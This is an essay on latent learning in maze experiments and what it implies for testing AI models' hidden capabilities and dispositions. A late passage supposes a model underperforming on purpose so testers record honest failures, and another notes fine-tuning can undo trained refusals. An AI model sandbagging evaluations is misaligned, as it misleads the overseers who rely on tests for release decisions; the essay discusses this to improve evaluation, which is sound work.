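# Learning that behavioural tests miss until it is expressed

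## Learning without performance: the first experiments and the basic terms

Latent learning is learning that does not show in a subject's behaviour until conditions change. H. C. Blodgett introduced the term in 1929, in a study of rats that ran a maze for days with little sign of improvement. Once they had found food at the end, they made far fewer wrong turns almost at once. A long argument followed: Thistlethwaite's 1951 review listed seventy-six references on the subject, and Philip Jensen (1957), in *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning*, put the number of studies since that review at thirty or more.

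The argument depends on a distinction between learning and performance. Learning here means a lasting change, produced by experience, in what a subject would do under some conditions. Performance is what the subject does under the conditions tested. Experimenters observe only performance and have to infer learning from it. People who test AI models from outside make a similar inference, because a model may have acquired an ability or tendency in training that no test has yet brought out.

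### Blodgett's rats

Blodgett ran the experiment at Berkeley, where Edward Tolman, the psychologist most closely associated with latent learning, had his laboratory. The maze had six units, each with a way on and a blind alley, and doors kept the rats from retracing their steps. Once a day, each hungry rat went through the maze from one end to a goal box. Blodgett counted entries into blind alleys, which are the errors shown in all the graphs.

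One group of rats found food in the goal box from the first day, which was the ordinary procedure in maze research. Another group found the box empty for six days and ate in their home cages about two hours after each run. From day 7 on, these rats found food in the goal box every day. The remaining group went through the same change on day 3. The food was a wet mash, according to Croake (1973), in *Aprendizaje sin reforzamiento*, a critical review of this literature.

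A rat first reaches the food at the end of its run on day 7, so it makes that day's errors before it has ever eaten in the maze. The food could affect its runs only from day 8.

In Croake's account, the unfed rats entered as many blind alleys on day 7 as on day 1. Their errors then fell so steeply that they almost immediately did as well as the rats that had found food all along. The day-3 group showed the same kind of drop four days sooner. Blodgett concluded that the rats had learned more during the unrewarded runs than their behaviour had shown.

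If only the day-7 group had existed, the drop could have been due to something else that happened that week, such as a change in handling. That explanation is less plausible when two groups switch on different days and the drop follows the food in both. For a few days, the day-7 rats also served as an unfed comparison for the day-3 rats. But after day 7 every rat was eating in the maze, so Blodgett had no group to show how rats would have performed on an eighth or ninth day without food.

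### Tolman and Honzik's larger version

Tolman and C. H. Honzik filled that gap in 1930. They used a longer maze of 14 T-shaped units and larger groups of rats, again with one run a day. A rat that turned at random in each unit, and entered each blind at most once, would average seven errors a run, against three in Blodgett's six-choice maze. One group always found food, one never did, and one found it from day 11 on.

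Ormrod (2008), in *Studying Cognitive Phenomena with Behaviorist Techniques*, sets out what each group should have done if learning required reinforcement, which is a consequence, such as food for a hungry rat, that makes the preceding behaviour more likely. The predictions and results compare as follows.

| Group | Prediction if learning needs reinforcement | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Food every day | Steady improvement | Steady improvement |
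| No food at any time | No improvement | Some improvement, but not much |
| Food from day 11 | No improvement before day 11, then a slow start like that of the first group | Some improvement before day 11, then a sudden drop in errors to the level of the first group or below it |

The late-fed rats' errors dropped suddenly on their first run after finding food in the maze, the earliest the drop could have appeared. In Macmillan's textbook figure *Latent learning of a maze*, they perform as well on day 12 as the rats that had been rewarded for the previous eleven days.

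Each comparison group tests a different explanation for that drop. The experimenters treated the late-fed and never-fed rats alike for ten days. If errors had fallen on day 12 only because the rats had already run the maze eleven times, they should have fallen in both groups, but only the late-fed rats showed the drop. A figure from another textbook, Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, shows that the never-fed rats improved only slightly over 17 days.

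The always-fed rats show that one meal in the goal box is not enough to teach the maze. At the start of day 2, an always-fed rat has run the maze once and eaten there once. At the start of day 12, a late-fed rat has also eaten there once, but has run the maze eleven times. The always-fed rats improved steadily over many days, with no sudden improvement after their first meal, so the late-fed rats' ten extra unrewarded runs must have contributed something.

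How much the rats learned from the ten unrewarded days is less certain than it seems. Philip Jensen objected that designs of this type have no adequate control group. By day 11 the late-fed rats know the maze better than beginners do, have been handled more, and may differ in hunger, and any of these differences might help them run well once there is food. Control rats left in a plain box for ten days would not get the experience of progressing through a maze, and running them through a different maze might teach them turns that interfere with the new ones. Jensen preferred designs in which the animals explore freely before any food appears, because an experimenter can give the controls an equal period of exploration somewhere else.

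The choice of measure also affects how we interpret the results. Tufts University's *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction*, a teaching handout, plots running time for the three groups, where most textbooks plot errors. Running time is more ambiguous, since a rat that knows the way can still run slowly. Errors reflect what the rat knows more closely, though a rat with nothing to gain might look into a blind alley it could have avoided.

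Ormrod infers from the late-fed rats' results that they had learned as much as the always-fed ones, which goes slightly beyond the data. If performance can fail to reflect learning before the food arrives, it can also fail to reflect it afterwards, so equal error counts on day 12 do not establish equal learning. Ormrod notes that the late-fed rats did better than the others, which is odd if they had learned the same amount. It is safer to conclude that the late-fed rats had learned much more than their first eleven runs showed.

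Croake lists six studies with procedures like Blodgett's that found the effect and two that did not, one by Reynolds in 1945 and one by Meehl and MacCorquodale in 1949. Croake suggests that the two failed because they used dry food instead of wet mash, and adds that Reynolds's rats had already run other mazes. These explanations were made after the fact by a reviewer who mostly sides with Tolman, and they may or may not be right. Philip Jensen interpreted Reynolds's study differently. He concluded that the rats had learned, because they were already avoiding the blind alleys before any food appeared. On that reading, Reynolds replicated the learning but not the finding that it stayed hidden until food was introduced.

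### Three questions under one name

These experiments bear on at least three questions, and answering one does not settle the others. Later writers often treat the experiments as the answer to a single question.

The main dispute became whether learning needs reinforcement, as several leading theories of the time held. The rats in the unfed groups got no food in the maze, but they may have got something else they wanted, such as release from the maze at the end of each run. In the memoir *Edward Chace Tolman*, Ritchie (1964), one of Tolman's collaborators, credits the experiments with exposing ambiguities and confusions in the belief that rewards are necessary for learning. This is probably a fairer description than saying that the experiments refuted the belief.

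Blodgett asked whether learning must show in behaviour as soon as it occurs. Philip Jensen writes that Blodgett used the term "latent learning" for any learning that might occur without showing in performance, and wanted to know whether learning and performance were tied as closely as behaviourists of John Watson's school implied. But by the 1950s researchers were applying the term to nearly any study of learning without obvious reward, whether or not the learning was hidden.

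Learning without reinforcement is different from learning that doesn't show in behaviour. Suppose a rat learns a maze for food, and the experimenter then lets it eat its fill and puts it back at the start. It may well sit still, so that the learning doesn't show even though reinforcement produced it. A theorist who thinks reinforcement is indispensable to learning can accept this case. The never-fed rats of 1930 are the reverse case, since they improved a little without food and the improvement showed as it happened.

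The rat might learn a chain of habits, such as turning left at one corner and right at the next, or it might gain some knowledge of how the maze is laid out, which Tolman came to call a cognitive map. Either would produce fewer errors on day 12, so counting entries into blind alleys doesn't show which the rat has learned.

Textbooks have been careless in describing latent learning. Lumen Learning's *Other Types of Learning* defines it as learning that is "not reinforced and not demonstrated until there is motivation to do so", which combines two separate claims. Ormrod discusses them under separate headings. In *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, Robert Jensen (2006) reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks published between 1948 and 2004 and found persistent errors, including the assertions that the experiments prove unequivocally that learning needs no reinforcement,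 that behavioural theories could not account for the results, and that the cognitive map is the only explanation.

The two camps agreed on most of the facts. Both accepted that rats make fewer errors and run faster with experience, but *Goals and Habits in the Brain* recounts that views on the underlying cause were starkly polarised. Both also largely accepted that errors dropped after the first feeding, but disagreed about why. Clark Hull, the most systematic of the reinforcement theorists, added a term for incentive to his theory in response to this drop.

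### Testing a language model from outside

A language model is a computer program that takes in a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. What it returns depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training begins with random weights. The model receives a passage of real text, assigns probabilities to each next token, and a training procedure compares these with the tokens that actually came next. The usual measure of error over a passage is

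L(w) = −Σₜ log p_w(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where w stands for the weights and xₜ for the token at position t. L is small when the model gave high probability to what in fact followed. The procedure then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers L and moves on to more text, for trillions of tokens.

Training a model to predict text does not target any particular skill. But a system that has learned some chemistry can predict text about chemistry more easily, and the same is true of computer code. Developers therefore have to test the model to find out what it can do, because nobody specified its abilities in advance.

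Developers usually then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, a person or an automatic check scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more probable. This scoring is the closest equivalent to food in the goal box. Because the earlier stage of training provides an error signal at every token, the old question of whether learning needs reinforcement has no clean counterpart for these models, though the question of whether learning must show in behaviour at once does. The psychologists in the maze dispute did not make this comparison, and it is used here as an analogy to keep the terms clear, not as evidence about models.

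A black-box evaluation tests a model only by giving it inputs and observing its outputs. For example, a tester might want to know whether a model can find security flaws in software. The tester collects programs with known flaws, writes instructions, perhaps gives the model a way to run code, lets it make several attempts at each program, and reports the fraction it solves. The tester never looks at the weights or at the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer. Methods that do are called white-box methods. The weights normally stay fixed during a test, so the tester can start the same model from the same state a thousand times, whereas each of Blodgett's rats could go through day 7 only once. But from a thousand runs under one set of conditions, the tester learns mainly how the model behaves under those conditions.

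A tester may be looking for a capability or a disposition. A capability is a task the model could do under some attainable conditions. Let s(c) be the model's success rate under conditions c, which include the wording of the instructions, the tools and the number of attempts. The capability corresponds to the highest value of s(c) under any conditions that somebody could realistically create, while a test measures s(c) under only one or a few of them. Apart from lucky guesses and answers that leaked into the training text, a test can therefore understate a capability but not overstate it. One clear success is enough to show that the model has the capability, but a failure doesn't rule it out. Elicitation is the effort to get the model's best performance through better prompts, better tools or fine-tuning.

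A disposition is what the model tends to do when given certain inputs. A model that can write working malicious code but refuses almost every time a user asks for it has the capability and a disposition to refuse. Another model might tend to mislead its users but do it badly. To assess a disposition, the tester needs to know how often the behaviour occurs on the inputs the model will receive in use, rather than how well the model can perform at its best. A tendency that appears only on rare inputs is easy to miss. In these terms, Blodgett's unfed rats on day 7 were probably capable of a nearly clean run but not disposed to make one.

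The difference between performance and capability can have serious consequences when a release decision depends on a test. Suppose a developer will release a model with ordinary safeguards if it solves fewer than a fifth of a set of hacking tasks. The model solves 8 per cent, and the developer releases it. A month later, somebody outside the company uses better tools and a better prompt to get it to solve 45 per cent. The test measured the model's performance accurately, but the developer mistook the result for the limit of the model's capability. The safeguards in place now suit a much weaker model, and the users outnumber the testers and have more time. If the developer has published the weights, it cannot withdraw them, and anyone with enough computing power can fine-tune the model further.

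Detecting a disposition that isn't there causes a delay and some unneeded precautions, and the developer can correct the error with a later test. A missed disposition can do harm even if no outsider tries to bring it out, because an ordinary user may unknowingly supply the input that triggers it.

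## The behaviourist view: learning is known by what the subject does

Blodgett's only evidence that the unfed rats had learned the maze was how they ran once there was food in it. Behaviourists argued from this that if the evidence for learning is always a change in behaviour, a claim about what an animal has learned should amount to a claim about what it does, or would do, in circumstances that an experimenter can describe. If someone says that a rat knows the maze but can't say what the rat would do differently as a result, no experiment can check the claim. Edwin Guthrie, one of the leading behaviourists, complained that Tolman's theory left the rat "buried in thought". A theorist who credits the rat with a map in its head still has to explain how the map makes the rat turn left or right.

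Beyond this, behaviourists disagreed about a great deal. Abramson (2013), in *Problems of Teaching the Behaviorist Perspective in the Cognitive Revolution*, objects that textbooks usually present only Watson and Skinner at their most extreme and leave out neobehaviourists such as Hull and Kenneth Spence, who made extensive use of intervening variables. These are quantities inside the animal that a theorist infers from what can be observed. Abramson counts Tolman as a behaviourist too. Hull, Spence, Guthrie and Skinner said different things about Blodgett's rats, and evidence against one of them often doesn't count against the others.

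### Hull: the habit was there and the incentive was not

Hull wanted to predict the exact probability of each response on each trial. As Sharp (2024), in *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, describes the method, Hull calculated these probabilities from inner quantities such as habit, drive and incentive, and tied each quantity precisely to observable events. Hull, in *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries* (1949), gave the strength of a learned response as a product:

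E = D × V × K × J × H

E is the strength of the tendency to respond. D is drive, which for a hungry animal depends on the hours since it last ate. V depends on the intensity of the stimulus that triggers the response, and J shrinks as the delay before the reward grows. K is incentive, which rises with the weight of food the animal gets. H is habit strength, which grows with the number of reinforced trials N according to H = 1 − 10^(−aN), where a is a constant. Hull's last book, *A Behavior System* (1952), kept habit, drive and incentive as multipliers.

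In Hull's *Principles of Behavior* (1943), the size of the reward limited how strong a habit could become. By 1949, it affected K instead of H. A tiny reward could therefore build a habit as fast as a large one, though the habit would show much less in behaviour.

Suppose V, J and drive are all 1, and a rat has run the maze often enough to have a habit of 0.8. With a weak incentive (K) of 0.2, its response strength is 1 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. When it then finds food, K rises to 1 and response strength rises to 0.8, although the rat has formed no new habit. If we choose a = 0.07, so that ten reinforced runs produce a habit of 0.8, the same formula gives the gradual improvement of rats that found food from the start.

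| Rat | Habit (H) | Incentive (K) | Response strength (E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fed, after 1 run | 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Always fed, after 10 runs | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Unfed, after 10 runs | 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Unfed for 9 runs, finds food at the end of the 10th | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 |

These numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern Tolman and Honzik found. A single meal greatly improves the performance of a rat with a strong habit and hardly changes that of a beginner.

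Multiplying every response tendency by the same incentive factor, K, leaves their order unchanged, so it does not by itself explain a drop in errors. Hull's explanation used two other postulates. When responses compete, the animal makes whichever is stronger at that moment, and each strength fluctuates randomly from moment to moment. Suppose the habit of taking the correct turn is 0.8 and the habit of entering the blind alley is 0.6. At K = 0.2 the strengths are 0.16 and 0.12, a difference of 0.04. At K = 1 the difference is 0.2. If the strengths fluctuate independently and roughly normally, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, the rat takes the wrong turn about 39 per cent of the time at K = 0.2 and about 8 per cent at K = 1. A change in incentive alone can therefore remove most of the errors.

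Hull's explanation requires that the rats got some small reward even on the days without food. If incentive (K) depended on food alone, it would be zero in an empty maze, the product would be zero, and the rats would not run at all. Hull also held that a habit grows only when a response is followed by a reduction in some need, so rats that got no reward would not have formed one.

### Spence and Guthrie: habits without reward

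Spence, who carried on Hull's programme at the University of Iowa, avoided both assumptions. In *Behavior Theory and Conditioning* (1956), he proposed that a habit grows each time the animal makes the response, whether or not a reward follows. He also added drive and incentive instead of multiplying them: E = (D + K) × H, where E is response strength, D is drive, K is incentive and H is habit. With a drive of 1, a habit of 0.8 and no incentive, a rat has a response strength of 0.8, and a full incentive doubles it to 1.6.

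Spence also suggested how food in the goal box could affect a turn near the start. In his account, parts of the eating response, such as chewing and salivating, become attached to the sights and smells of the maze and excite the rat as it runs. Incentive is therefore something the rat learns. This account fits results as sudden as Blodgett's a little awkwardly, because one meal would have to attach these responses to places some distance from the food. But Spence had moved most of the way to Tolman's position on whether habits need reward, while still using habits rather than maps to explain behaviour.

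Guthrie had never thought that reward was necessary. In his theory, an animal that makes a movement in the presence of certain stimuli will tend to make the same movement when those stimuli return. Food matters because it stops the animal from doing other things, so the last movement it made stays attached to the situation. In a maze, the last thing a rat does at each junction is leave by the open path. Rats should therefore learn to take the open path without any food.

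Guthrie's account easily explains how unfed rats could learn, but it has trouble explaining why Blodgett's rats showed so little learning until they were fed. Guthrie could reply that eating changes the stimuli, because a rat that has eaten in the maze runs it in a different bodily state. That may be true, but it doesn't let us predict how large the change should be.

Later experiments on conditioning also count against contiguity as a sufficient cause of learning. In the effect known as blocking, which Sharp describes, an experimenter first pairs a tone with food until the tone reliably produces a response, and then presents the tone and a light together, again followed by food. The animal learns little about the light, although light and food have occurred together as often as they would in ordinary training. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner, who was a student of Spence's, explained this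 with the equation

ΔV = β(λ − ΣV)

ΔV is the change in the associative strength of one stimulus on a trial, β is a learning rate, λ is the most strength the food can support, and ΣV is the combined strength of all the stimuli present. If the tone already has a strength of 1 and λ is 1, the light gains β(1 − 1) = 0. These experiments show that two events can occur together many times and produce very little learning. They used signals for food, not mazes, so they don't directly refute Guthrie's account of the rats.

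### Skinner: no inner quantities at all

Skinner (1950), in *Are Theories of Learning Necessary?*, rejected the distinction between learning and performance as other psychologists used it. In Skinner's description, theorists watch an animal get out of a box faster and faster, decide that this is only performance, and place the learning in a bond or habit that they cannot observe. Skinner called this "the use of theory as a refuge from the data". A psychologist who explains a rat's run by saying that it expects food must then explain the expectation, which is at least as hard as explaining the run. Skinner meant the objection to apply to Hull's quantities as well as Tolman's expectancies.

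Skinner proposed to define learning as a change in the probability of a response, and to estimate that probability from the rate at which an individual animal responds. Mazes were poor instruments for this because a count of right and wrong turns does not give a continuous measure for one animal, and averaging over a group does not fix this. That is a fair criticism of Blodgett's graphs, since a steep fall in a group's average does not show how abruptly any one rat changed, but it doesn't explain why the fall followed the food.

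One of Skinner's experiments comes close to the problem of hidden learning. Skinner trained twenty pigeons to peck at a key with a complex pattern projected on it, then moved them to ordinary living quarters to be used for breeding. Four years later, the last four went back into the darkened box, hungry. They did nothing while the key was unlit, but when the pattern appeared, all four pecked quickly and at length. One struck the key within two seconds, on the exact spot that had once brought food, and pecked about 700 times over the next hour without receiving any food.

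For four years nothing in these birds' behaviour had shown that they would do this. Skinner thought it enough to say that the probability of pecking was high when the pattern was lit and the bird was hungry, and close to zero when the key was dark. He saw no need to add that the birds had carried a memory or a habit around with them. His description works only because it includes statements about what the birds would have done in circumstances they were not in. His account can therefore treat latent learning as a response probability that depends on conditions the experimenter has not yet arranged.

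Skinner also reported a result that fits Hull's multiplication fairly well. After eight rats had learned to press a lever for food, Skinner stopped the food and tested four of them on days when they were very hungry and four on days when they were less hungry. The hungrier rats pressed more, but multiplying the less hungry rats' curve by a constant brought it roughly into line with the other. Hunger seemed to scale the amount of pressing without changing the course of its decline.

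Textbooks have often confused Skinner's position with Hull's. Robert Jensen's review, *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, lists as a persistent error the claim that Skinner was a stimulus–response theorist who held that learning requires reinforcement. Of the textbooks reviewed, 21 had appeared since 1999. Skinner's own writing supports Jensen. In his 1950 paper, Skinner treats the law of effect, the principle that rewarded responses become more likely, as a procedure for changing the probability of a response, and does not claim that no other procedure would work. Hull's and Spence's equations support Jensen on another point. Whatever their other faults, they explain the main result, which many textbooks say behavioural theories could not explain.

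### The experiments on the behaviourist side

Some behaviourists doubted that there was a result to explain. They could point to the failed repetitions by Reynolds and by Meehl and MacCorquodale. Croake lists six successes and two failures, but the studies on the list from after 1930 are evenly split. Herb in 1940 and Wallace, Blackwell and Jenkins in 1941 found the effect, and two other studies did not. The four earlier successes are Blodgett's own experiment, Tolman and Honzik's, and two others from 1928 and 1929.

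Croake's suggestion that dry food caused the failures is plausible because Blodgett's rats were thirsty as well as hungry, and a wet mash would have relieved both needs. Hull could also attribute the failures to dry food. If it raised K only from 0.2 to 0.3, a habit of 0.8 would produce a rise in response strength from 0.16 to 0.24, which a small experiment could easily miss. So the failures make the effect look fragile, but they don't help much in choosing between Hull and Tolman.

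For their 1951 experiment, MacCorquodale and Meehl built a copy of Blodgett's maze and let rats that had gone 28 hours without food explore it, with no food or water inside. After two days, they put each rat at the start and let it move freely until it reached the goal box. The rats avoided the blind alleys significantly more often than chance. MacCorquodale and Meehl reasoned that, since none of the usual rewards was present, getting out of a blind alley must itself have been reinforcing.

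This result confirms that rats learn something about a maze without food, as Tolman had been saying for twenty years. But the learning showed in their behaviour before any food arrived, so it was not latent in Blodgett's sense. MacCorquodale and Meehl's own explanation also does not easily account for Blodgett's unfed rats, which had to get out of blind alleys as well but were entering as many after six days as on the first. Rats may learn more from exploring freely than from one run a day through doors that close behind them.

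### Is leaving the maze a reward?

Hull's account requires some reward on the days without food, and the usual candidate is removal from the maze. At the end of each run, the experimenter lifts the rat out of the goal box and returns it to its home cage. If rats dislike the maze, this would reinforce whatever behaviour took them to the goal box. Even slight relief could build a strong habit, because habit strength (H) depends on the number of rewards and not on their size. The later meal in the home cage is a weaker candidate, because in Hull's equation the effect of a reward decreases exponentially with delay.

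The explanation may be circular. If the only evidence that release is rewarding is that the rats learned, then release cannot explain why they learned. The problem extended well beyond mazes. Postman (1947), in *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect*, described reinforcement as still a matter of "heated controversy" almost forty years after the law's first formal statement, and Meehl (1950), in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect*, replied to the charge of circularity. Meehl required that a reinforcer work in more than one situation. Once an experimenter has shown that an event strengthens one response, they can legitimately predict that it will strengthen others. To test release in this way, one could give a rat a choice between two empty boxes, lift it out of one immediately but leave it in the other for several minutes, and see whether it comes to prefer the box with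 the quick exit.

Behaviourists made a similar complaint about Tolman. According to Sharp, they objected that flexible behaviour was the evidence for a cognitive map, while the map was defined as whatever made flexible behaviour possible.

In 1940, Buxton tested more directly whether release from the maze acted as a reward. Rats spent three nights in a maze of twelve T-shaped units, and Buxton put them in and took them out at varying points, so release did not regularly follow arrival at the goal box. Buxton then made each rat hungry, let it eat a few bites in the goal box, and moved it to the start. According to Croake, the rats that had explored the maze did better at finding their way back to the food. Release could not have rewarded one particular route, because it had not consistently followed one.

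So release at the goal cannot be the general explanation of learning without food, though it may well have contributed in Blodgett's procedure. Buxton's result does not rule out the relief of getting out of a blind alley, which a freely exploring rat can experience wherever it starts. A defender of reinforcement can still argue that this relief is the reward. But if every dead end in every maze provides that reward, it is hard to design a maze experiment without it.

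### Capability as performance under stated conditions

Researchers who test AI models often define capability in a way Skinner would have recognised, though they don't cite the maze literature. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines it by a model's probability of solving a task. Below a vanishingly small bound, success is effectively impossible; above a higher threshold, the model has the capability; the range between them is the frontier of what the model is learning. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of test items that share the same conditions. It treats one failed item as very weak evidence, since the wording may have been ambiguous or the scoring program may have parsed the answer incorrectly.

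*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which concerns models that handle images as well as text, writes the conditions into the definition:

Cap(X; a) = P(X = 1 | do(A = a))

This is the probability that the model succeeds at task X under the conditions the tester sets for the skills or facts that X depends on. The tester can leave the model to work these out, supply them correctly, or supply false ones. Suppose the task is to add up the values in a bar chart. A model might succeed 30 per cent of the time unaided and 90 per cent of the time when the tester gives it the correct values. The model can add but has difficulty reading the chart. If the conditions weren't stated, the two percentages would look like contradictory measurements of one ability.

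The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) give the most careful version of this idea in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*. They begin with what they see as most researchers' working assumption, that a model can do something if it does it reliably under at least some background conditions. These conditions include the wording of the prompt and the method of choosing each next word from the model's probabilities. Harding and Sharadin accept most of this view, but object that a model can succeed reliably by accident. BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely because it relied on simple cues such as shared words. Its performance fell when researchers wrote examples in which those cues gave the wrong answer.

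Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition. Roughly, a model is able to do a task if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it tries. A model counts as trying to add two numbers when adding is the best explanation of its output, which doesn't imply that it has intentions. They offer a behavioural test for this. The output should change when the tester changes something that matters to the task, and otherwise stay the same. A model that is adding will answer 57 to 23 + 34, give a different answer to 24 + 34, and still answer 57 if the tester writes "plus" instead of the symbol in the first sum. A model instructed to answer 57 to everything fails the test because its answer stays the same when the numbers change.

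To apply the definition, the tester writes many questions, runs them under several sets of background conditions, discards the outputs that were not attempts, and calculates the success rate on the rest. If the rate is high under any set of conditions, the model has the capability. Discarding non-attempts can change the result a lot. Suppose a model attempts to write malicious code in response to 2 per cent of requests, refuses the others, and succeeds in 90 per cent of its attempts. It succeeds on only 1.8 per cent of all requests (0.02 × 0.9), but the tester judges its capability by the 90 per cent.

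The calculation resembles Hull's, although Harding and Sharadin do not discuss Hull. Both multiply a factor for what the subject has acquired by a factor for whether the subject acts on it, and we can't tell from a low product which factor is small. The comparison should not go further than that, because a refusal that developers trained into a model differs from the absence of food.

Harding and Sharadin use the distinction to explain what different elicitation methods do. Putting worked examples in the prompt mainly gets the model to attempt the intended task, while asking it to write out its reasoning makes an attempt more likely to succeed. Training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly reduces its attempts and leaves the ability in place. As indirect evidence of this, they point out that a small amount of fine-tuning undoes the refusals.

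HELM, a framework for comparing language models that Percy Liang and colleagues published in 2022, used the same prompting strategy for every model, on the grounds that prompts are part of how users behave. Harding and Sharadin argue that this confuses performance with capability, because a prompt that suits one model may hamper another. They think a fair comparison would test each model under the conditions in which it does best, provided that it is really attempting the task and not just repeating an answer contained in the prompt. This seems right if the question is what a determined user could get a model to do. Someone choosing a model for a customer-service desk may learn more from a fixed prompt, and Harding and Sharadin allow for that by defining a narrower kind of ability, relative to the setting in which people will use the model.

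How reliably a model must succeed depends on the task. A translation tool that works one time in a hundred is useless, but a model that finds a working attack on a computer system one time in a hundred may be dangerous, because an attacker can check each attempt automatically and keep going. With 200 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 87 per cent. Harding and Sharadin accept that for some harmful behaviours a single success may be enough to cause concern.

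### An ability that no test has shown

On the behaviourist view, to say that a subject has an untested ability is to predict what it would do under some conditions. Skinner, for example, accepted talk of a "reserve" of unmade responses as long as it meant only the curve of responding one would expect to see after the rewards stopped. Similarly, saying that a model has a hidden ability to design a pathogen means that it would design one under some conditions. Whoever makes this claim should be able to suggest what those conditions are, or at least how to look for them. This requirement is useful in AI testing, where it is easy to suspect a model of having almost any hidden ability.

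*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes latent capabilities, which a tester can bring out by prompting or by adjusting the model's internal activity, from absent ones, which the model could acquire only through further training. But a tester who has tried fifty prompts without success doesn't know whether the capability is latent or absent. Under Harding and Sharadin's procedure, a model counts as unable only if no set of background conditions produces reliable success, so a failed search leaves the same uncertainty.

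Hull's measure of habit strength, H, depends on the number of reinforced trials, so he could calculate a high value for a rat that had never yet run well. Nobody has a comparable formula for calculating, from a language model's training text, the probability that the model can find a particular flaw in a particular program.

A model that underperforms deliberately would be a further problem for the behavioural test. Suppose a model answers every addition problem with the correct sum plus one. Its answers change with the numbers and not with the wording, so it passes the test for trying to add, and a tester would record its wrong answers as honest failures. Harding and Sharadin could reply that "giving the sum plus one" explains the answers better than "adding" does. A tester would soon notice this with sums, but would be much less likely to think of the better explanation for a long piece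 of scientific planning, which can be slightly wrong in countless ways.

Harding and Sharadin accept that two capabilities might produce identical behaviour under all conditions, and that deciding what a model is trying to do may require looking at its internal computations. They also raise a case that their definition handles badly. Suppose developers trained a model so thoroughly that it never attempted to produce hate speech, whatever anyone typed. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but it seems natural to say that training had removed the ability. Harding and Sharadin suggest amending the definition so that a model has an ability only if there is some action that it has a real probability of taking and that would lead to success. Under the amended definition, the model has lost the ability even if its weights still contain everything it once used to write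 hate speech.

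## The cognitive view: behaviour shows only part of what has been learned

Tolman argued that a rat running a maze learns its layout, and that its behaviour on any one day draws on only part of that knowledge. He compared the brain to a map room. The rat attends to only some stimuli and combines them into a rough map of routes and places, and this cognitive map determines which way it turns. He compared his opponents' idea of the brain to a telephone switchboard, in which signals from the senses go straight to the muscles and learning strengthens some connections and weakens others.

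A rat's map of a maze can be narrow or broad. A narrow map, which Tolman called a strip map, holds a single route from the start to the food, while a broad one covers more of the surroundings. As long as the maze stays the same, rats with either kind will run equally well, so an experimenter who counts their errors can't tell which kind they have. The difference appears when the usual route is blocked or the rat starts from somewhere new, because only a rat with a broad map can then find another way to the food.

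Blodgett and McCutchan later built a simple version of such a test, which Goodman (2021) describes in *Place vs. Response Learning*. In a plus-shaped maze, the rat always starts from the north arm and finds food in the west arm. It may learn to go to the west arm or to turn right, and either will get it to the food. The experimenter then starts it from the south arm. The rat turns left if it has learned the place, but right, into the east arm, if it has learned the movement. Tolman expected rats to learn places more naturally than movements, and his own first comparison supported this. But in later experiments that Goodman describes, either kind of learning could dominate, depending on factors such as the amount of training and what the rat could see from the maze.

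Delmore (2024), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that Tolman never broke with behaviourism, although many textbooks present the cognitive map as that break. Tolman presented the maps in a popular lecture in 1947, hardly mentioned them in the rest of his career, and in 1959 was still describing his inner terms as "merely an aid to thinking". According to Delmore, Tolman used maps as diagrams of the causes of behaviour, and he and Hull disagreed as fellow behaviourists about how far psychology should rely on physiology. This argument is convincing about Tolman's career as a whole but less so about the lecture, in which Tolman said that something like a map forms in the rat's brain, a statement Delmore has to treat as a figure of speech.

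### Food on one side, water on the other

Tolman thought that an experiment from a rival laboratory was probably the best demonstration of latent learning. At Iowa, Spence and Lippitt ran rats in a Y-shaped maze with food at the end of the left arm and water at the end of the right. The rats had eaten and drunk their fill before each day's runs. Whichever end they reached, the experimenters then moved them to a cage with other rats, which was enough to keep them running. They made four runs a day for a week, two to each side. Spence and Lippitt then made some of the rats hungry and the others thirsty. On the first test run, the hungry rats went more often to the food side, and the thirsty rats to the water side.

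Both arms had led equally often to the same mild reward, so the habits of turning left and right should have been about equally strong. Hull's incentive term multiplies every habit alike, so it can't explain why a hungry rat would prefer the left. The rats must have connected each side with what was there. Croake adds that the experimenters made rats thirsty if they had tended towards the food during training, and hungry if they had tended towards the water, so a correct choice went against the rat's earlier preference. But Croake reports that when the experimenters swapped hunger and thirst the next day, the rats did not change sides.

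A reinforcement theorist could reply that finding food slightly rewards even a sated rat, and that in Hull's theory a slight reward is enough to build a habit if it comes often. Thistlethwaite tested this in 1951 with two groups of sated rats, which ran a Y-maze twice a day for six days. One group found wet mash at the end of one arm on both daily runs, and the other group found it on only one. When Thistlethwaite tested them hungry, both groups chose the correct arm, and the rats that had found food half as often did just as well. Equal scores on a single choice are weak evidence of equal learning, but Hull's formula would not lead us to expect them.

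Spence and Lippitt also tried the experiment with rats that were thirsty during training, but it failed. By the end of training, about 95 per cent of the rats were running to the water. The experimenters then made the rats hungry, but they kept running to the water side, as if they had learned nothing about the food on the other.

Tolman could have explained this failure, because he held that very strong motivation produces narrow maps. Another possibility is that the rats knew where the food was but had too strong a habit of going to the water. Thirsty rats in an experiment by Walker reached the same 95 per cent, and were then kept thirsty for seven days with the water removed. They gradually came to choose the two sides equally often. When Walker made them hungry, they chose the food side significantly more often. This looks like hidden knowledge that appeared once the habit of going to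 the water had faded. But the rats also visited the food side far more during those seven days than before, and they may have learned about the food only then.

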